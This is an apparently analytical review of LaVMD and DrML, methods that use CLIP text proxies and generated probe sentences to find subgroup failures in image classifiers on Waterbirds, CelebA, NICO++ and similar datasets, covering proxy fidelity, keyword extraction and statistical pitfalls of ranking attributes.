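The image proxy is fairly close to the target on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the target's subgroup accuracies differ by 50 points or more. On NICO++, the target's accuracy differs by only 11.6 points between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, and even the best text proxy is off by 17.6 points. Its accuracy on any one NICO++ subgroup is therefore a poor estimate of the target's, though it could still rank the subgroups correctly if its errors were similar in size and direction.

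On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best text proxy comes slightly closer to the target than the image proxy does. This is surprising because the text proxy uses an adapter fitted to images but applies it to sentences, which should add error. The explanation is probably that some of its errors cancel out and that the best of several configurations benefits from chance. The errors don't cancel this way on NICO++. The best text proxy there is 17.6 points from the target on average and the image proxy is 8.2, so the two proxies must differ by at least 9.4 points on average.

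The linear adapter's figures are about what one would expect if it had learned nothing useful. The first version of the paper used different classifiers with similar bugs. A proxy that called every bird a landbird would have a mean difference of 40.1 points from that version's Waterbirds classifier, and one that called everyone dark-haired would have a mean difference of 28.6 points from its CelebA classifier. NICO++ has six classes, so random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time, 58 to 70 points below the target. The linear adapter's poor results may be due more to how Jiang and colleagues trained it than to linear maps themselves, since other methods use linear maps to connect classifiers to CLIP.

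The proxy can also match the target's accuracy on a subgroup without making the same predictions. If each classifies 36% of the pictures of waterbirds on land correctly, they could agree on as few as 28% of those pictures. This disagreement matters little for finding bugs, where the aim is to learn which subgroups fail and by how much, but it matters a great deal for explaining a particular mistake.

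Research on distillation gives little reason to expect a perfect copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which they measure mainly as the share of inputs on which student and teacher predict the same label. When they used small networks to classify handwritten digits, a student given enough examples agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. When they used ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, agreement was far lower, even though student and teacher had the same architecture and so could in principle have matched exactly. They attribute much of the problem to optimisation, because the student did not fully match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that fidelity always fell short of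 100%.

LaVMD's adapter is also limited because it receives only CLIP's vector, so it can't use any information that CLIP left out. When two images have nearly the same CLIP vector but different features in the target classifier, the adapter's output for both has to fall somewhere between those features.

Stanton and colleagues also warn that agreement can mislead, because two accurate classifiers often agree even if neither has learned from the other. For example, classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of the test images. To control for this, they distil a second student from an independently trained teacher and check whether it agrees with the original teacher just as often. The same control would suit LaVMD, with a second adapter fitted to another ResNet-18 trained on the same data, to check that each proxy resembles its own target more than the other target.

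### Blond men in the first version

The first version of the paper gives accuracies for individual subgroups, which show detail that an average difference can obscure. The revised version uses different classifiers and normalisation, so their figures are not comparable.

Jiang and colleagues tried four ways of treating CLIP's vectors. They used them raw, centred them as in DrML, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or applied mean-variance normalisation, which was their own choice at the time:

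$$z_v \leftarrow \frac{z_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}, \qquad z_t \leftarrow \frac{z_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $z_v$ is an image vector and $z_t$ a text vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all images or all texts. Dividing by $\sigma$ corrects for the difference in spread between images and texts, which centring alone does not. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for images, and a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for texts. An image value of 0.14 and a text value of −0.03 are both one standard deviation above their means. Centring turns them into 0.04 and 0.02, while mean-variance normalisation turns both into 1.

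The table shows the accuracy of the target on images and of the text proxy on sentences, in percent.

| Subgroup | Target | Raw | Centred | Mean-variance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| landbirds on water | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 75.0 |
| waterbirds on land | 36.1 | 42.4 | 48.9 | 45.7 | 35.9 |
| waterbirds on water | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
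| dark-haired women | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| dark-haired men | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| blond women | 81.6 | 100 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 100 |
| blond men | 30.2 | 97.5 | 48.1 | 32.5 | 2.5 |

Two details in the paper need correcting. When it compares normalisations and losses, it swaps "waterbird" and "landbird" relative to its own list of subgroup accuracies. The table here follows that list. For noise on the two blond subgroups, the paper prints 1.00 and 0.025, which are presumably fractions rather than percentages.

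The target classifies 30.2% of images of blond men correctly. On raw vectors, the text proxy classifies 97.5% of the sentences about blond men correctly, so an engineer would conclude that the target handles blond men almost perfectly. With the same target and sentences, centring the vectors lowers the proxy's figure to 48.1%, and mean-variance normalisation lowers it to 32.5%.

Finding the bug, though, requires only the difference in accuracy between subgroups. The target is 51.4 points less accurate on blond men than on blond women. For the text proxy, the difference is 2.5 points on raw vectors, 41.3 with centring and 54.4 with mean-variance normalisation. Centring alone is enough to reveal this failure, even though it overstates the accuracy on blond men by 18 points. On raw vectors the failure almost disappears. The reported percentages are consistent with 160 sentences per subgroup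 and, if so, 2.5 points is a difference of four sentences.

Raw vectors do far less damage on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land score well below the other subgroups under all four treatments. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with a set of 800 sentences, one for each of 200 species in four places. DrML uses a set of this size, and its sentences name the species but not the class. A sentence about a blond man contains the class name, which could push the proxy towards the right answer unless the vectors are well aligned.

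### Why DrML's proof does not carry over

DrML's proposition that images and captions get the same scores covers only linear classifiers. LaVMD's text proxy ends in a linear layer, but the adapter before that layer is nonlinear, so the proposition doesn't apply to the proxy as a whole.

The argument would still work with a linear adapter. Suppose the adapter maps a CLIP vector $v$ to $Bv + b$, where $B$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant. Suppose also that the modality gap $g$ is constant and that images do not vary along it. Then $Bg$ adds the same amount to every image's output, and $b can supply that amount instead. A penalty on $B$ pushes $Bg$ to zero, after which an image and its caption get the same output. But the linear adapter is the one whose proxy was off by 29 to 65 points.

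The argument partly extends to a network with hidden layers. The first layer computes $Uv + c$ before its nonlinear step, and a penalty on $U$ would push $Ug$ to zero for the same reason. But Jiang and colleagues do not mention such a penalty among the adapter's training settings, and without one nothing removes the weight that $U$ has along the gap at the start of training. The residual connection also carries CLIP's vector past the hidden layers with the gap still in it. Later layers can cancel this constant for images, but the constant is different for a sentence, so the correction learned from images no longer fits.

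DrML's experiments with a small nonlinear network are also inconclusive. The network transferred to captions better than the linear classifier on MS-COCO, but on ImageNet it was less accurate on both images (66.9% against 70.9%) and sentences (77.6% against 85.2%). These networks also predicted labels directly, whereas LaVMD's adapter has to produce several hundred features as input to a separate layer.

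In practice LaVMD relies on normalisation, which would be enough for any adapter if the gap were constant. Real gaps vary from pair to pair, so some differences remain after normalisation, and a nonlinear network can magnify them. The amount of magnification has to be measured in each case.

### Rare subgroups in an average loss

The adapter's loss is an average over images, so each subgroup counts in proportion to its size. If $p_g$ is the share of subgroup $g$ and $\mathcal{L}_g$ the loss on its images, then

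$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g} p_g \, \mathcal{L}_g$$

Images of blond men make up about 1% of CelebA, but they are the ones the engineer most needs the proxy to get right. If the adapter's loss on them were ten times its loss on everyone else, the total loss would be only 9% higher than if the losses were equal.

A small distance between features also doesn't guarantee the same label. Consider a target with two features and the classes "waterbird" and "landbird", and let the weights for "waterbird" minus those for "landbird" be $(2, -1)$. For an image with features $(0.5, 0.9)$ the difference in scores is

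$$2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.9 = 0.1$$

and the target predicts "waterbird". If the adapter produces $(0.45, 0.95)$, it is only 0.07 away, but the difference in scores is now −0.05 and the label becomes "landbird". If it produces $(1.0, 1.9)$, it is 1.12 away and the difference is still 0.1. The loss is far worse in the latter case, although the prediction is the same.

Labels flip most easily when the two scores are close. That is probably common for bias-conflicting images, in which the bird favours one class and the background the other. In the first version of LaVMD, for example, the image proxy for Waterbirds with the L1 loss was within 2.3 points of the target's accuracy on three subgroups, but on waterbirds on land its accuracy was 57.1% and the target's was 36.1%.

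A more extreme case comes from CelebA, where Jiang and colleagues tried not only L1 and L2 but also fitting the adapter to the target's output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting image proxy labelled everyone dark-haired, so it got 100% of dark-haired people right and 0% of blond people. Judging by the subgroup shares and the target's accuracies, this useless proxy would still agree with the target on about 87% of CelebA's pictures. The L1 and L2 proxies got 31.3% and 28.0% of blond men right, close to the target's 30.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 182 blond men, which would mean that the L1 proxy got two more right than the target and the L2 proxy four fewer.

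Work on model compression has found a similar pattern. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) reports that compressing a blond-hair classifier disproportionately changed its behaviour on CelebA images from under-represented groups. *Compress and Compare* (2024) repeated the test on a ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed. Errors rose by 64.9% on images not labelled male and 145.5% on images labelled male. An approximation made by removing weights or by fitting an adapter can look good on average and be worst on the rare images, although the two methods are different.

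Fitting the adapter to the target's own training set may make the imitation worse. A network can memorise its rare training images, as Sagawa and colleagues found with ResNet-50. If the target has memorised the few waterbirds on land in its training set, its features lead to the right label for those pictures but often to the wrong one for new pictures of the same kind. An adapter fitted to the training pictures would then imitate a more accurate classifier than the one in use. The Waterbirds image proxies are consistent with this explanation. With all three losses, they are more accurate than the target on waterbirds on land (57.1% with L1, 45.9% with KL and 40.5% with L2). The CelebA proxies don't show the same pattern, so memorisation is at most part of the explanation.

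Stanton and colleagues compared the two choices of data, using groups of ResNet-56 networks as teachers. Distilling on the teacher's own training images made the student more accurate but less faithful to the teacher than distilling on images the teacher had not seen. This is useful for a student meant for deployment, but a student meant to reproduce the teacher's bugs needs to be faithful, so fresh unlabelled images would be the safer choice.

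The training set could also give the proxy bugs that the target doesn't have. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water, so an adapter can lower its loss by linking water in CLIP's vector to the features the target uses for waterbirds, even if the target ignores the background. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) tests five distillation methods on data with this kind of correlation, created by pasting handwritten digits into the corner of ImageNet pictures at different rates. In the first version, Jiang and colleagues also tested LaVMD on a CelebA classifier without the gender bias, and the text proxy reassuringly indicated no gender bias.

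### Choosing a configuration without subgroup labels

The engineer has to choose a loss, a normalisation and the depth of the adapter, and the text proxy's fidelity depends heavily on such choices. In the revised version the mean difference on CelebA ranges from 3.6 to 21.7 points. The best choice is also not the same for every dataset. Averaging the differences in the first version's table over the four subgroups of each dataset gives, in points:

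| Treatment of CLIP's vectors | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.9 | 22.1 |
| Centred | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Mean-variance | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Noise | 1.8 | 12.2 |

Noise is the best treatment on Waterbirds by a wide margin, but on CelebA it leaves the text proxy with 2.5% accuracy on blond men, far below the target's 30.2%. Centring is slightly worse than no treatment on Waterbirds and much better on CelebA. Mean-variance normalisation is a sensible compromise across the two, but seeing that requires this table, which can't be made without the target's accuracy on every subgroup. Someone who has those accuracies has already found the bug and doesn't need a text proxy.

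One can check the image proxy without subgroup labels, so the reasoning is not completely circular. The check is to run the proxy and the target classifier on new unlabelled images and count how often they agree. Comparing how often each predicts each class would have exposed the CelebA proxy that labelled everyone dark-haired. Low agreement within one predicted class would be another warning sign. These checks are weakest for rare subgroups, since if 1% of the images show blond men, a thousand images contain only about ten of them.

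The step from images to sentences is harder to check. With captioned images from the task, one could compare the image proxy's prediction for each picture with the text proxy's prediction for its caption, as Zhang and colleagues did on MS-COCO. The captions would need to mention the class, and enough of the pictures would need to come from unusual contexts. Another option is to tune the method on datasets with known bugs and use the same settings for new classifiers. The results for noise show that this is risky, since settings tuned on Waterbirds alone would have performed badly on CelebA.

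## Writing the test sentences and ranking attributes

A text proxy can only reveal failures that the test sentences describe. If no sentence mentions water, the test won't show that the target misclassifies landbirds on water, however faithful the proxy is. DrML and LaVMD get their attributes from different sources, but both score an attribute by how much the predictions change when a sentence mentions it.

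### Attribute lists written by people

Zhang and colleagues took their attributes from the records of how each dataset was built. For Waterbirds, these are the 200 bird species and the four backgrounds. For FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, they are race (seven values), age (nine) and gender (two). For dSpritesV, which contains computer-drawn shapes, they are shape (triangle or square), colour (six values) and size (three). One sentence for each combination of values gives 800 sentences for Waterbirds, 126 for FairFace and 36 for dSpritesV. They also put each combination into 80 templates, which makes 64,000 sentences for Waterbirds.

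The Waterbirds list was almost certain to reveal the bug, because its four places are the backgrounds that cause it. Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not cherry-pick attributes, but an engineer with a new classifier would not already know what causes its errors. They argue that a useful list is still easy to write. For a self-driving car, it could include weather, traffic, pedestrians and buildings, and for a guitar, colour, material, location and size. They accept that a first list may miss important errors, and suggest improving it as results come in.

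A hand-written list works for failures that somebody already suspects. For example, an engineer who knows that backgrounds can mislead a classifier will include backgrounds. The list is weakest at finding bugs that nobody thought of, which are more worrying.

### From a prompt to candidate attributes

LaVMD replaces the hand-written list with words from Llama2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. The procedure of Jiang and colleagues has five steps:

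1. Ask the language model for "some image descriptions" of the task's subject with a given class "and some details". For CelebA, the subject would be a celebrity and the class blond hair.
2. Clean the output with simple preprocessing.
3. Extract keywords from the cleaned text with an algorithm called YAKE. The keywords are the candidate attributes.
4. Combine candidate attributes and class names in templates to make probe texts.
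5. Run the probe texts through the text proxy, compute the error gap for each pair of class and attribute, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. The revised version of the paper keeps 36 attributes per class.

The formal definition uses one set of attributes for every class. This helps the method find spurious correlations, because words typical of one class are good candidates for the failures of another. For example, a language model asked to describe waterbirds will mostly put them on lakes and may never put one in a forest, which is the case where the target fails. But the same model will mostly put landbirds in forests, and if "forest" enters the list that way, the method can test it on waterbirds too.

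In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call this way of getting attributes "human-free". The revised version mentions noise words that a person has to filter out. This filtering brings back some of the weakness of hand-written lists, because someone deleting words that look irrelevant may delete one that names a shortcut nobody expected.

### How YAKE scores a word

YAKE was designed to find the words that best represent a document. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas (2019), in *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*, describe five features that it computes for each word $w$:

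- $W_{\text{case}}$ reflects how the word is capitalised.
- $W_{\text{pos}}$ reflects its position and favours words near the start.
- $W_{\text{freq}}$ reflects how often it occurs.
- $W_{\text{rel}}$ reflects how many different words appear next to it.
- $W_{\text{sent}}$ reflects how many different sentences contain it.

YAKE combines them into one score, and a lower score means a more important word:

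$$S(w) = \frac{W_{\text{rel}} \, W_{\text{pos}}}{W_{\text{case}} + \dfrac{W_{\text{freq}}}{W_{\text{rel}}} + \dfrac{W_{\text{sent}}}{W_{\text{rel}}}}$$

The feature $W_{\text{rel}}$ appears three times, and increasing it always makes the score worse. A word such as "with" can stand next to almost anything, so a long list of different neighbours suggests that a word carries little meaning of its own. As an invented example, suppose "lake" has $W_{\text{rel}} = 1$, $W_{\text{pos}} = 2$, $W_{\text{case}} = 0.5$, $W_{\text{freq}} = 1.5$ and $W_{\text{sent}} = 0.5$. Its score is $2 / 2.5 = 0.8$. If "very" has the same values except for $W_{\text{rel}} = 2$, its score is $4 / 1.5 \approx 2.7$, and it ranks far below "lake".

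YAKE also considers phrases of up to three words. A candidate $k$ that occurs $\text{Tf}(k)$ times gets the score

$$S(k) = \frac{\prod_{w \in k} S(w)}{\text{Tf}(k)\,\big(1 + \sum_{w \in k} S(w)\big)}$$

If "bamboo" scores 0.2, "forest" scores 0.3, and "bamboo" and "bamboo forest" each occur four times, the phrase gets $0.06 / (4 \times 1.5) = 0.01$ and the word "bamboo" gets $0.2 / (4 \times 1.2) \approx 0.04$. The phrase therefore ranks higher, which is useful when it names a more specific background.

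The developers' page, INESC TEC's *Yet Another Keyword Extractor (YAKE!)*, stresses that YAKE needs no training, dictionary or other documents for comparison, which makes it convenient for text that a language model has just produced. The older TfIdf score multiplies a phrase's frequency by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the phrase. If the descriptions of each class were combined into one document, TfIdf would show which words set one class apart from the others, which YAKE can't do when run on a single text.

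YAKE's measure of importance also only partly suits this purpose. An attribute that appears in one description out of several hundred scores poorly on frequency, although the classifier may fail in that rare context. If the language model introduces its descriptions with a stock sentence, the words in that sentence score better because they appear early. The score also doesn't depend on whether a word names something visible, so "beautiful" could score as well as "beard", even though an engineer could collect a group of pictures only for "beard".

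Variants of a word can also take up several places in the list. Recent versions of the YAKE Python package have an option to merge forms such as "tree" and "trees".

### Turning words into sentences

LaVMD compares the basic probe text "a photo of {attribute} and {class}" with "a photo of {class}". Jiang and colleagues vary the wording with CLIP's 80 ImageNet templates.

Joining an attribute and a class name with "and" works for any attribute without grammatical analysis, but the result is often odd. "A photo of water and landbird" could describe a bird standing on a lake or a picture of two unrelated things. If the attribute is an adjective or a verb, the sentence is barely grammatical. DrML's hand-written attributes allow a template that states the relation, "a photo of a {species} in the {place}". Fluent sentences like this predicted accuracy on images better than bare lists of attributes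 did.

Many of the 80 templates don't suit a classifier of ordinary photographs, because they were written for a benchmark that also includes drawings and toys. Zhang and colleagues print 59 of them, and 26 of those describe something other than an ordinary photograph, such as a tattoo, an origami figure, a plastic model or a doodle. Combining these mechanically with an attribute produces sentences like "a plastic landbird and water". A classifier for bird photographs will never receive such an image, so its response to the sentence is weak evidence of the errors it will make in use. An engineer would do better to replace these templates with ones written for the task.

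### The error gap on sentences

LaVMD estimates the error gap by replacing both sets of images, those with the attribute and those of the whole class, with sentences. Let $t_j(y,a)$ be template $j$ filled with class $y$ and attribute $a$, and $t_j(y)$ the same template with the class alone. With $n$ templates, the text error gap is

$$\Delta_T(y,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(M_T(t_j(y,a)), y\big) - \ell\big(M_T(t_j(y)), y\big) \Big]$$

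where $M_T$ is the text proxy and $\ell$ counts errors as before.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the proxy gets these results on 80 sentences of each kind:

| Probe text | Correct | Error rate | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird | 76 of 80 | 0.050 | |
| landbird and water | 52 of 80 | 0.350 | +0.300 |
| landbird and forest | 78 of 80 | 0.025 | −0.025 |

"Water" ranks first and is a candidate bug. "Forest" has a slightly negative gap, so mentioning it makes the proxy a little more accurate. A larger gap always means more errors. One sentence in the revised paper describes a larger gap as a sign of higher accuracy on images, which contradicts the paper's definition.

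The comparison sentence is only an approximate counterpart of the class average on images. That average depends on the mix of images, whereas the vector for a sentence that only says "landbird" depends on what CLIP associates with the word, probably including typical surroundings. The text gap therefore can't estimate the size of the image gap. This doesn't affect the ranking of attributes within a class, because they share the same comparison sentences.

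Counting only right and wrong labels also discards information. If the proxy's probability for "landbird" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when a sentence mentions fog, the label stays the same and the gap for "fog" is zero. A class that the proxy labels correctly in nearly every sentence will have almost no gaps. With an error rate of 0.05 on the plain sentences, no attribute can have a gap below −0.05, so the score can reveal little about which attributes help the classifier.

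### Why 80 rewordings are not 80 samples

A rise in the error rate from 5% to 35% would be overwhelming evidence if it came from 80 independent photographs. It is weaker evidence when it comes from 80 rewordings of one phrase, because the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. Of the 59 templates that Zhang and colleagues print, 42 form pairs that differ only in "a" and "the", such as "a blurry photo of a {class}" and "a blurry photo of the {class}". Every sentence about landbirds and water also contains those same two words, so if CLIP gives "water" an unusual vector, all 80 sentences are affected.

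Statisticians express this loss with an effective sample size. If the errors on any two of $n$ sentences have correlation $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 80 sentences, the effective number of sentences is about 16 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.05 and about five if it is 0.2. Adding more templates barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 20 in the first case and five in the second.

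Using the same templates with and without the attribute removes one source of noise, because a template that the proxy misclassifies in both versions adds nothing to the gap. But this can't remove the peculiarities of the attribute word itself, which appears in only one version.

The text proxy is deterministic, so repeating a sentence gives the same answer. The 80 results describe how the proxy responds to different wordings, but an engineer wants to know how the target responds to different images. The average over wordings can be very precise and still be wrong about the images, for example because the adapter fits that subgroup badly. Adding more sentences would not correct this error.

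Testing different words for the same thing would give more varied evidence. If "lake", "sea", "pond" and "river" all raise the error rate on landbirds, the cause is less likely to be a quirk in one word's vector. Longer descriptions could also help. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of asking a language model such as GPT-3 for many descriptions of a class and feeding them directly to the classifier. LaVMD uses Llama2-7B to generate such descriptions, but its keyword step keeps only single words and short phrases, and the variety then comes from the templates.

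### What happens with hundreds of words

Testing many words makes false alarms more likely. A word is harmless if images with that attribute produce no more errors than other images of the class. If each harmless word has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold $\epsilon$, a list of 400 harmless words will produce about 20 false alarms per class, or about 120 across the six classes of NICO++.

How large a gap can arise by chance depends on the effective number of sentences. Suppose that all 400 words are harmless and that the proxy mislabels 5% of sentences, as it does for plain "landbird" in the example. Treating the effective number as if it were a number of independent sentences gives rough figures for how many words would still reach a gap of 0.30, the value for "water":

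| Correlation between errors | Effective sentences | Harmless words with a gap of 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | practically none |
| 0.05 | 16 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 9 |

If the sentences are independent, or have a correlation of 0.05, the gap for "water" is hard to explain by chance. If the correlation is 0.2, nine harmless words would show a gap at least as large by chance. Smaller gaps are even less reliable. With 16 effective sentences, about 17 harmless words would show a gap of roughly 0.14 or more.

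The Bonferroni correction, a common precaution, divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 400 words and an overall rate of 5%, each word would have to pass a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.0125%. Under the same rough assumptions, that requires a gap of about 0.33 with 16 effective sentences and 0.75 with five. Many real bugs would fail this test, so it is more useful to treat the ranking as a list of candidates and check the top ones on images.

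Keeping a fixed number of words makes this check more necessary, because a list of the 36 largest gaps has 36 entries even for a classifier without bugs. In NICO++, each class has five bias-conflicting contexts, so 36 words per class must include several names for the same context, false alarms, or failures that the dataset's makers didn't plan.

An engineer can also select words using half of the templates, then measure their gaps again with the other half. The selected words' gaps are large partly because of chance effects of particular wordings, and the second measurement removes that inflation. Templates that differ only in "a" and "the" have to stay in the same half, or the two halves will share most of these chance effects. A misleading vector for the word itself would still affect both measurements.

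### Influence as a Shapley value

DrML has a second score, which uses predicted probabilities instead of labels. It measures the influence of an attribute $a$ on a class $c$ with the Shapley value, a formula that comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attributes and $p_c(F)$ the average predicted probability of class $c$ on sentences that mention the attributes in $F$, the influence is

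$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \subseteq \mathcal{A} \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|F|!\,(|\mathcal{A}| - |F| - 1)!}{|\mathcal{A}|!} \Big( p_c(F \cup \{a\}) - p_c(F) \Big)$$

The bracket is the change in probability from adding $a$ to a sentence that already contains the attributes in $F$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders of the attributes in which exactly those in $F$ come before $a$. So the influence is the average change from adding $a$, over all orders.

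In an invented example with two attributes, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.50 for a plain sentence, 0.80 with "ocean", 0.40 with "flying" and 0.90 with both. Adding "ocean" first raises the probability by 0.30, and adding it after "flying" raises it by 0.50, so its influence is the average, 0.40. Adding "flying" first lowers the probability by 0.10, and adding it after "ocean" raises it by 0.10, so its influence is zero. The two influences add up to 0.40, which is the total change from 0.50 to 0.90. The influence of "flying" is zero only because its two opposite effects cancel out, and an engineer who looked only at the Shapley values would miss both effects.

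The number of subsets doubles with each additional attribute. With ten attributes, each attribute has 512 sets $F$ to consider, and with LaVMD's hundreds of candidates an exact calculation is infeasible. Many combinations would also make no sense, since a photograph rarely shows both an ocean and a bamboo forest. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example for Waterbirds, in which they compare sentences such as "A photo of {species} on the ocean" and "A photo of {species}" and average the difference in the probability of "waterbird".

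For the class "waterbird", they report these influences:

| Place | Influence |
|---|---|
| ocean | +0.306 |
| natural lake | +0.071 |
| broadleaf forest | −0.154 |
| bamboo forest | −0.193 |

Mentioning the ocean raises the predicted probability of "waterbird" by about 31 percentage points on average, although the background should not matter. The signs of the effects match the spurious correlation in the training data. The difference between ocean and lake is more surprising, because both count as water in Waterbirds. The classifier may rely on open sea more than on lakes, in which case a single "landbirds on water" subgroup would mix a severe failure with a mild one. The difference could also come from the wording, since the paper lists the place as "Lake natural", an unusual phrase that CLIP may represent less clearly than "ocean".

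The influence of "ocean" is an average over sentences about all species, and a positive value means that the word shifts predictions towards "waterbird". This makes waterbirds easier to classify and landbirds harder. One influence value therefore implies two error gaps with opposite signs, but it doesn't determine their sizes, because a shift in probability changes the predicted label only if it crosses the decision boundary.

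On the other two datasets, the influences range from negligible to large. For "female" on FairFace, the largest value that Zhang and colleagues list is 0.023, for "very old", and they conclude that the classifier had learned no obvious spurious correlation. They trained the dSpritesV classifier only on orange triangles and green squares. The influence on "triangle" was +0.374 for orange, −0.332 for green and −0.118 for pink, which never appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues count the influence of pink as a discovered bias, but the classifier labelled 98.6% of the images of pink triangles correctly, so the influence measured in text led to few, if any, errors on images.

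### Comparing sources of attributes

In the revised version of LaVMD, Jiang and colleagues compare candidate words from the language model, image captions and the most frequent words in Wikipedia, using lists of 50 to 400 candidates. They test the lists on NICO++ and score the results with Precision@10, the share of the ten images ranked highest for a discovered attribute that belong to the true failing subgroup.

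| Source of candidate words | Precision@10 |
|---|---|
| Image captions | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Language model | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Frequent Wikipedia words | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The words that Llama2-7B produced for the task scored 0.42 with 50 candidates, 0.53 with 100, 0.56 with 200 and 0.55 with 400. They scored higher than the Wikipedia words, which were chosen without any knowledge of the task, only with 200 or 400 candidates.

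This is weak support for the language model's role in LaVMD, because the score depends heavily on the length of the list. If the model's knowledge of the task were the main advantage, it should show most clearly in short lists, where each word matters. The rise from 0.42 to 0.56 suggests that the words for many failing contexts come late in the keyword ranking, perhaps because YAKE favours words central to the text over words for its setting. Doubling the list again brought no gain, perhaps because the new words added as many false alarms as useful candidates.

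NICO++ is also a favourable test for a list of frequent words, because its contexts, such as water, grass, rock and autumn, have common English names. Such a list would probably do much worse on chest X-rays or satellite images, where the relevant attributes have technical names, and a language model might be far more useful there. The comparison is also little evidence about newer language models, since Llama2-7B was small even for 2023.

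Captions did best, probably because they describe the actual pictures. If some photographs of land vehicles in the dataset show snow-covered grass, a caption may mention it, while a language model writes sentences without access to the pictures. But captions require images, which weakens LaVMD's claim to be sample-free. They also can't suggest contexts missing from the available pictures, which is where testing with sentences is most useful.

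Part of the shortfall may come from the text proxy, which matches the target poorly on NICO++ and could cause errors even with a perfect word list. Running the method with the dataset's own context names as candidates would separate this problem from flaws in the word list, because any remaining errors would come from the ranking and the retrieval of images.

### What a language model is likely to leave out

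A language model asked to describe a class tends to produce typical descriptions. Pairing each class with words from the other classes adds some unusual combinations, such as waterbirds in a forest, but only when the context is typical of another class in the task. The method would miss a classifier's failure on waterbirds in car parks, because car parks aren't typical of either waterbirds or landbirds.

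Spurious correlations are harder to guess because they come from how a particular set of pictures was collected, and the language model has no information about that. For example, if all the photographs of one disease come from a hospital whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner, the model's description of the disease will not include the mark. LaVMD's prompt does not describe how the data was collected, but an engineer who knows could add that information.

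People describe what a picture shows more often than how it was taken, and a model trained on their writing will probably do the same. But blur, poor lighting, cropping and low resolution can all cause errors. CLIP's templates cover several of these, with phrases such as "a dark photo of the {class}" and "a low resolution photo of a {class}". LaVMD averages over the templates, so an effect that occurs in only one or two of them almost disappears from the result. Listing the errors by template as well as by attribute would reveal the effect without additional test sentences.

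Finally, LaVMD tests one word or short phrase at a time, so it can miss failures that occur only when attributes are combined. A classifier might handle men with blond hair and people in hats but fail on blond men in hats. A list of 400 words contains 79,800 pairs, and testing them all with 80 templates would take about 6.4 million sentences per class. DrML does test combinations, because each of its sentences states a value for several attributes, but this is feasible only because its lists are short.

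## How well text probes find known failures

The simplest way to check a text-based test is to run it on a classifier whose failures are already known. Zhang and colleagues did this with DrML, and Jiang and colleagues did it with LaVMD. DrML's sentences ranked subgroups fairly well, and LaVMD returned the expected words, such as "man" for blond hair and "water" for landbirds. Both methods also flagged subgroups or words with little or no evidence of a failure. Precision@10, the score Jiang and colleagues use to compare LaVMD with other methods, does not penalise these extra findings.

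### Ranking subgroups with sentences

DrML treats each combination of attributes, such as one bird species in one place, as a subgroup. Zhang and colleagues measured the classifier's performance on each subgroup's sentences and on its real images, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two. This correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 if the subgroups fall in the same order on sentences as on images, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

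The full method reached a correlation of 0.65 on Waterbirds, 0.56 on FairFace and 0.70 on dSpritesV. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.65 means the sentences order about 73% of subgroup pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures are about 70% for FairFace and 75% for dSpritesV.

The table shows how the correlation changed as they improved the sentences. The last two rows use artificial images in place of sentences.

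| Input for each subgroup | Score | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of attributes | right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| One list of attributes | probability | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| One fluent sentence | probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fluent sentence in 80 templates | probability | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| One generated image | probability | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
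| 20 generated images | probability | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Scoring subgroups by the predicted probability of the correct label, instead of by whether the prediction was right, helped on all three datasets. With a single text per subgroup, a right-or-wrong score leaves most subgroups tied, and the probability breaks those ties. LaVMD counts right and wrong labels, so it could probably gain from the same change, though less, because it already averages over 80 templates.

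Better wording mattered most on FairFace, where replacing a bare list with a phrase like "a photo of a {race} {age adjective} {gender}" raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.57. Adding the 80 templates then changed the Spearman correlation by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks, rose by 0.01 to 0.03. We would expect such small changes if rewordings of a sentence add little independent evidence.

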